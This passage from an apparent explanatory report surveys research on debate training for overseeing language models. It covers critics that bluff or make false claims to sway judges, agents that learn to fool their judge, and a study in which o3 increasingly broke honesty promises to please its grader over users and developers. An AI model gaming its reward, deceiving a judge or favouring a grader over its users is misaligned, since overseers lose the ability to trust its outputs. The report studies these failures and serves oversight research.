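In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge gave its verdict. The same model played both roles. If the agent's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
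| The correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the lone judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. That gain was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues reasonably put more weight on accuracy not falling as training continued. The reward keeps rising after accuracy peaks, so a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

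The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Training with the critic was slower because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the agent to solve problems.

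After training, the developer keeps only the agent's first answer and discards the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks lead the agent to produce correct and aligned solutions. This aim differs from giving an overseer honest arguments about one action. For example, a critic that objected to everything wouldn't help a programmer decide whether to delete old_build.

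The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it objected to almost every solution. It learned the same behaviour when the researchers instead told it to present the strongest case against every solution, so the reward had overridden the standard instructions. Many of its objections pointed to steps that the agent had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

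So training removed the critic's readiness to agree, which had probably made the fixed critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments so useful. But the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step. A critic that always objects can still help if its objections to wrong solutions are better than its objections to right ones.

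The agent didn't always explain its answers clearly either. It still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The accuracy figures count only final answers, so they don't show whether its reasoning improved.

### How critics fooled the judge

The good results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the agent's accuracy collapsed. The judge gave long critiques too much weight. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit.

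Training went similarly at all three lengths, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training with current models probably results in fooling the judge by default. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic has a natural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the agent must write one that withstands any attack.

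A critic limited to a hundred words can easily report that a backup has failed every night since 3 June, but may not have room to explain a fault that involves several files. If the critic can't explain a subtle error, the agent can earn reward for making it.

Other attempts to help the judge did worse:

- **Numbered steps.** The researchers had the agent write its solution as short numbered steps, which ought to be easier to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell faster. They suspect that the agent spent effort on the format that it could have spent on the mathematics.
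- **Comparing two solutions.** Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because it often chose for reasons other than correctness.
- **Fixed critics and draws.** In preliminary tests, using a critic that didn't train alongside the agent, or letting debates end in a draw, did no better than having no critic.

The most discouraging experiment tested whether a critic could learn to persuade a judge honestly. Kenton and colleagues kept the agent's solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned fairly well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

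The critic in this experiment could tell right solutions from wrong ones and had every incentive to be informative, but it still struggled to convey the truth because the judge didn't respond reliably to good explanations. Much of the theory instead treats the agent's incentives as the main obstacle.

The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to under fifty words. An agent without a critic then learned to fool it very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the agent reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic but no reply. With the normal judge, the extra reply had made no difference.

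The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often making false claims about what the solution contained, and the agent's replies were heated and accusatory. The judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the reply directed the judge back to the mathematics. An overseer who read these debates would have good reason to distrust both sides, even though the debates were making the agent more accurate.

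### Why similar experiments gave different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that reward hacking got worse during debate training. Their agent, a version of Qwen3, became more accurate at mathematics, but its critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their agent could solve before training if it had room to reason. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Judging solutions to these problems was also nearly as easy at the start as it could get, so a critic had little to gain from finding more real errors. Kenton and colleagues used more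 capable models and harder problems, so both the agent and its critic could still win more often by getting better at mathematics. They also limited the length of the critic's responses. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

An agent can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on how much more reward a right solution earns than a wrong one. Suppose each accepted solution earns a reward of 1, and a harsh critic cuts the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 90% to 40% and of wrong ones from 60% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution earns 0.35 more on average than a wrong one, up from 0.30.

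In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to study this with fewer resources. Instead of training an agent, they generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one the judge rated highest. Choosing from more solutions selects more strongly for the judge's approval, much as further training would. They could also select the critique that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

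One study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and critic, with weaker models as judges, on 28 problems in programming, formal proofs and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. On the programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated most convincing from a larger set lowered accuracy, even as the judge became more confident in the chosen solution. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

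Adding a critic generally raised accuracy and reversed the decline on programming problems. Letting the agent reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. The gain from adding a critic seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic was no better than none.

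The amount of pressure may explain the conflict. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains a trick that would get past a fixed critic. If researchers choose from 20 solutions, the trick has only a 2% chance of being among them. In a long training run, the agent will eventually produce the trick, earn a high reward and start to use it more often. A critic that trains alongside the agent can learn to expose the trick. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may help only once the agent has begun to exploit the fixed one. The researchers also say that their samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and that selecting solutions one problem at a time can't show whether a trick would spread to other problems.

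Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, has also had a first test with trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning on questions about long texts and found that two of the theory's assumptions did not hold: that each agent comes close to the best possible reply to the other's strategy, and that the training signal accurately reflects the rewards of the game.

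### Learning what the grader wants

As Friedl and colleagues showed, an agent that only aims to please its grader can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The test had three steps:

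1. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy read the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A model that ignores the grader's wishes has no reason to break it more often when it believes that the grader rewards completion.

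An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The same trend appeared even in trivial matters such as coding style. Over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Its choices changed much less during training when the conflict did not involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents instead of the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

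In a separate experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests. After this training, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

None of this training specifically rewarded explanations, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. But the late version of o3 behaved much like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe, in that it was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. If such an agent also had to explain its actions, it would probably write whatever it believed the overseer would score highly. Its explanations would be informative only if the overseer reliably rewarded informative ones.

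### When being right is the easiest way to win

Training an agent to convince a judge can lead it to answer correctly even when it has been told not to. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the agent to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes it revealed the instruction. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as an agent with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problems correctly was easier than defending wrong answers. They call the experiment a mild test, since a written instruction is probably easier to overcome than a harmful tendency that an agent has learned.

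Without a critic, the agent later began to fool the judge anyway. A simple model suggests why an agent might improve at first and then get worse. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, and let the judge accept right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. The average reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability p, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. If the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepts its answer, a small increase in p raises the expected reward by (a − b) times that increase. Making wrong answers more convincing raises b, and a small increase in b raises the expected reward by (1 − p) times that increase.

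Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time the judge accepts its answer. In this invented example, 60% of its answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Raising the share of right answers by 10 percentage points would add 0.05 to the average reward, while raising the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 10 points would add 0.04. If the agent learns to make wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 80% of them, the same increase in right answers adds only 0.01, while another 10-point rise in the acceptance rate for wrong answers still adds 0.04. The more wrong answers the judge accepts, the less the agent gains from being right, so a small amount of reward hacking can lead to much more. A critic that keeps the acceptance rate for wrong answers low prevents this.

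The result also depends on how hard it is for the agent to become more correct, and how hard it is to become more convincing. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, passing two easy tests took much less skill than writing a correct program, so the agent had little incentive to learn to do more. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of its problems unaided, which presumably made many wrong answers hard to defend at the start. The lone agent became more accurate than its judge before its accuracy fell. But improving at mathematics gets harder as the agent gets better, while a trick that makes one solution convincing often works on the next.

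Kenton and colleagues found further support for this when they trained agents on only a fifth of the problems. An agent rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised, while an agent rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on them. They suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, whereas the judge makes the same exploitable mistakes across many types. Learning to convince the judge therefore generalises more easily than learning to answer correctly. Even a few tasks on which the judge is easy to fool could affect an agent's behaviour on many others.

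Mathematics is probably a favourable case for training on a judge's approval, because the judge can work through a solution and find that it fails. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble recognising plausible but wrong arguments when a task has no objectively right answer. In the model, b would then be close to a from the start, and the agent would have little reason to learn to be right, even early in training.
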